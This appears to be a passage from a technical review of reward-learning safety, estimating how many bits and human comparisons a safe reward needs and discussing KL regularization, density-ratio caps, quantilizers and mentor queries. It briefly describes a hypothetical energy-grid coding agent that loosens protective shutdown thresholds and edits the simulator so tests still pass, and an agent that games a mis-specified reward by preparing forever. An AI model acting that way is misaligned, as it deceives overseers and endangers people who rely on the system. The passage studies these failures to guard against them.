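- The true rewards of different outcomes lie between −1 and 1, are independent of one another and follow the same distribution.
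- The set of outcome distributions that the agent can reach is independent of the true reward. Which policy leads to which of them may still depend on it, so an uninformed policy can do well.
- The primordial value is not negative.

For s = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, a safe reward needs at least 4 million bits, and at one in a billion it needs 4 billion. Reducing ε to one in a million raises the bracket to 9 bits. The requirement is inversely proportional to attainability but grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

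A simplified case shows where the factor 1/a comes from. Suppose outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the agent can reach only one group, determined by circumstances. One outcome in a thousand is safe. The agent picks the highest-scoring outcome in the reachable group, and the designer has to set the scores without knowing which group that will be. Identifying a safe outcome in one group takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and succeeding half the time takes about 4. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the designer has to provide about 4 million bits in total.

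### From bits to comparisons

A label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. If labels are the only source of information, getting 4 million bits takes at least 4 million comparisons.

Most labels carry less than one bit of information. If two outputs differ by a margin of 1 and either is equally likely to be the better one, people choose the worse output 27% of the time, so the label carries 0.16 bits. At a margin of 5, it carries 0.94 bits. If the developer is already 99% sure which output the labeller will choose, the label carries at most 0.08 bits. At 0.16 bits per label, collecting 4 million bits takes about 25 million comparisons, close to the size of the Skywork-Reward-V2 dataset.

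Repeating the same comparison adds less and less information. A million judgments of a single pair yield only about ten bits in total, because the estimate of the win rate is already fairly precise after the first few thousand. Other feedback can carry more information. A ranking of seven outputs can carry up to 12.3 bits, and a page of written instructions can carry thousands.

Meeting this minimum requirement does not make a reward safe. The bits also have to be about the outcomes the agent might choose.

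*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests far larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the reward counts outages and passed simulation tests, the agent might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and modify the simulator so that the tests still pass. An outcome here is the whole course of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might take millions or billions of terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, far more than labellers could supply.

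This estimate is illustrative and probably overstates the requirement, because the theorem counts the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, not to write one out in full. If one in a thousand possible logs is acceptable, about ten bits are enough to identify an acceptable one, even if the log fills a terabyte.

### Where the argument is weakest

Like the model of Aouad and colleagues, the theorem leaves out generalization. A second theorem in the same paper allows some generalization by dividing outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, but *a* becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell.

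The paper argues that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case where an agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none, the cell is no more likely to be attainable than any single outcome in it. The conclusion depends heavily on this correlation. If a cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the agent can reach at least one of them with probability 63%, and the factor 1/a falls from a million to 1.6.

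For a language model that answers prompts, the assumption looks wrong. If each prompt together with its answer counts as an outcome, the attainability of an outcome is the probability of its prompt, because the model can write any answer. With a million equally likely prompts and no generalization, the theorem requires 4 bits per prompt, or 4 million in total. But the model can refuse any prompt. If all refusals form one cell with the same reward, that cell is always attainable and the minimum drops to 4 bits. For an agent that acts in the world, the corresponding cell would contain the outcomes in which it leaves things alone. Those may be hard to identify with a reward that depends only on outcomes.

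The bits also do not have to come from comparisons. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on human writing, which contains a great deal of information about what people want. Comparisons then have to supply only the missing bits, and the theorem sets no minimum for those. It is unclear how many of the relevant bits pretraining provides.

An agent could also learn about people's preferences from the state of the world. Marklund and colleagues point out that people have shaped their surroundings to suit their preferences, and still do, and that they evolved to want things their surroundings already contained, such as oxygen. The March theorem, however, assumes that the set of reachable outcomes reveals nothing about the true reward.

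The number of bits needed also depends on whose uncertainty the prior describes. Marklund and colleagues use the designer's, because an agent's own prior is part of the design being evaluated. That uncertainty covers preferences the designer has but has not yet written down. With this choice of prior, pretraining supplies some of the bits a safe reward needs but does not reduce the total needed.

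The danger of a particular error also depends on the environment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an incomplete objective is unsafe depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) identifies two properties that make small errors severe: the agent cannot visit high-reward states often, and it can often visit states that help it reach them but bring little reward themselves. For example, a project might take 100 days, start with a day of preparation and bring a true reward of 1 when finished. If the learned reward wrongly gives 0.02 for each day of preparation, preparing forever earns 0.02 a day, while finishing projects earns about 0.01, so the optimized agent never finishes one. If projects took ten days, the same error would be harmless.

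Full optimization is an idealization, because developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly maximize any reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* leaves open when such systems are safe.

### Limiting the agent instead of perfecting the reward

The same paper proves that weak optimization can be useful even when the learned reward carries very little information, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. The law applies to KL-regularized training with strength λ = 1/β and a base policy that picks at random among the best uninformed policies. It also requires finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and some chance that these uninformed policies differ in true value. Under these conditions, for any limit on the information, however small, some learned reward within that limit and some λ above zero give an average true reward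 higher than the contemporary value.

The proof uses a learned reward equal to η times the true reward plus independent noise, with η as small as the information limit requires. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the uninformed policies. With η = 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, that rate is 0.0004 per unit of λ. The theorem therefore guarantees some gain, but the gain may be tiny, and the theorem does not specify which λ a developer should choose. The rule that the KL budget should grow like log n is one attempt to guide that choice.

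For learned rewards in general, the initial rate is the covariance between the learned and true rewards under the base policy. A developer can get a rough idea of its sign by checking how often labellers agree with the learned reward on fresh pairs from the base policy. If they agree on 60% of pairs, about 200 comparisons are usually enough to distinguish this from chance. However, a few outputs with extreme true rewards can still make the covariance negative.

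A cap on the density ratio, like the one in Sriraman and Block's method, protects more directly against rare outputs. With a cap of 20, a catastrophic output that had a one-in-a-million chance before optimization has at most a 20-in-a-million chance afterward, however wrong the learned reward is. A KL budget of 1 nat would allow that chance to rise to 9.5%. Cross and colleagues recommend a similar design, the quantilizer, which also picks at random from a top fraction of the options.

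The theorem does not apply if the reward can be updated after deployment. In the example with a million groups, a designer who learns, before the agent acts, which group is reachable needs about 4 bits instead of 4 million. But the correction has to arrive before the catastrophe, so the agent must detect when it needs a correction and request it.

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of its decisions is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Under additional assumptions, their algorithm brings both the share of decisions on which it asks and its total excess risk over the mentor's to zero. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that an agent could learn from regular corrections, an action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar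 ones, and some technical conditions must hold. The mentor demonstrates an action instead of comparing two, so the result does not translate into a number of comparisons.
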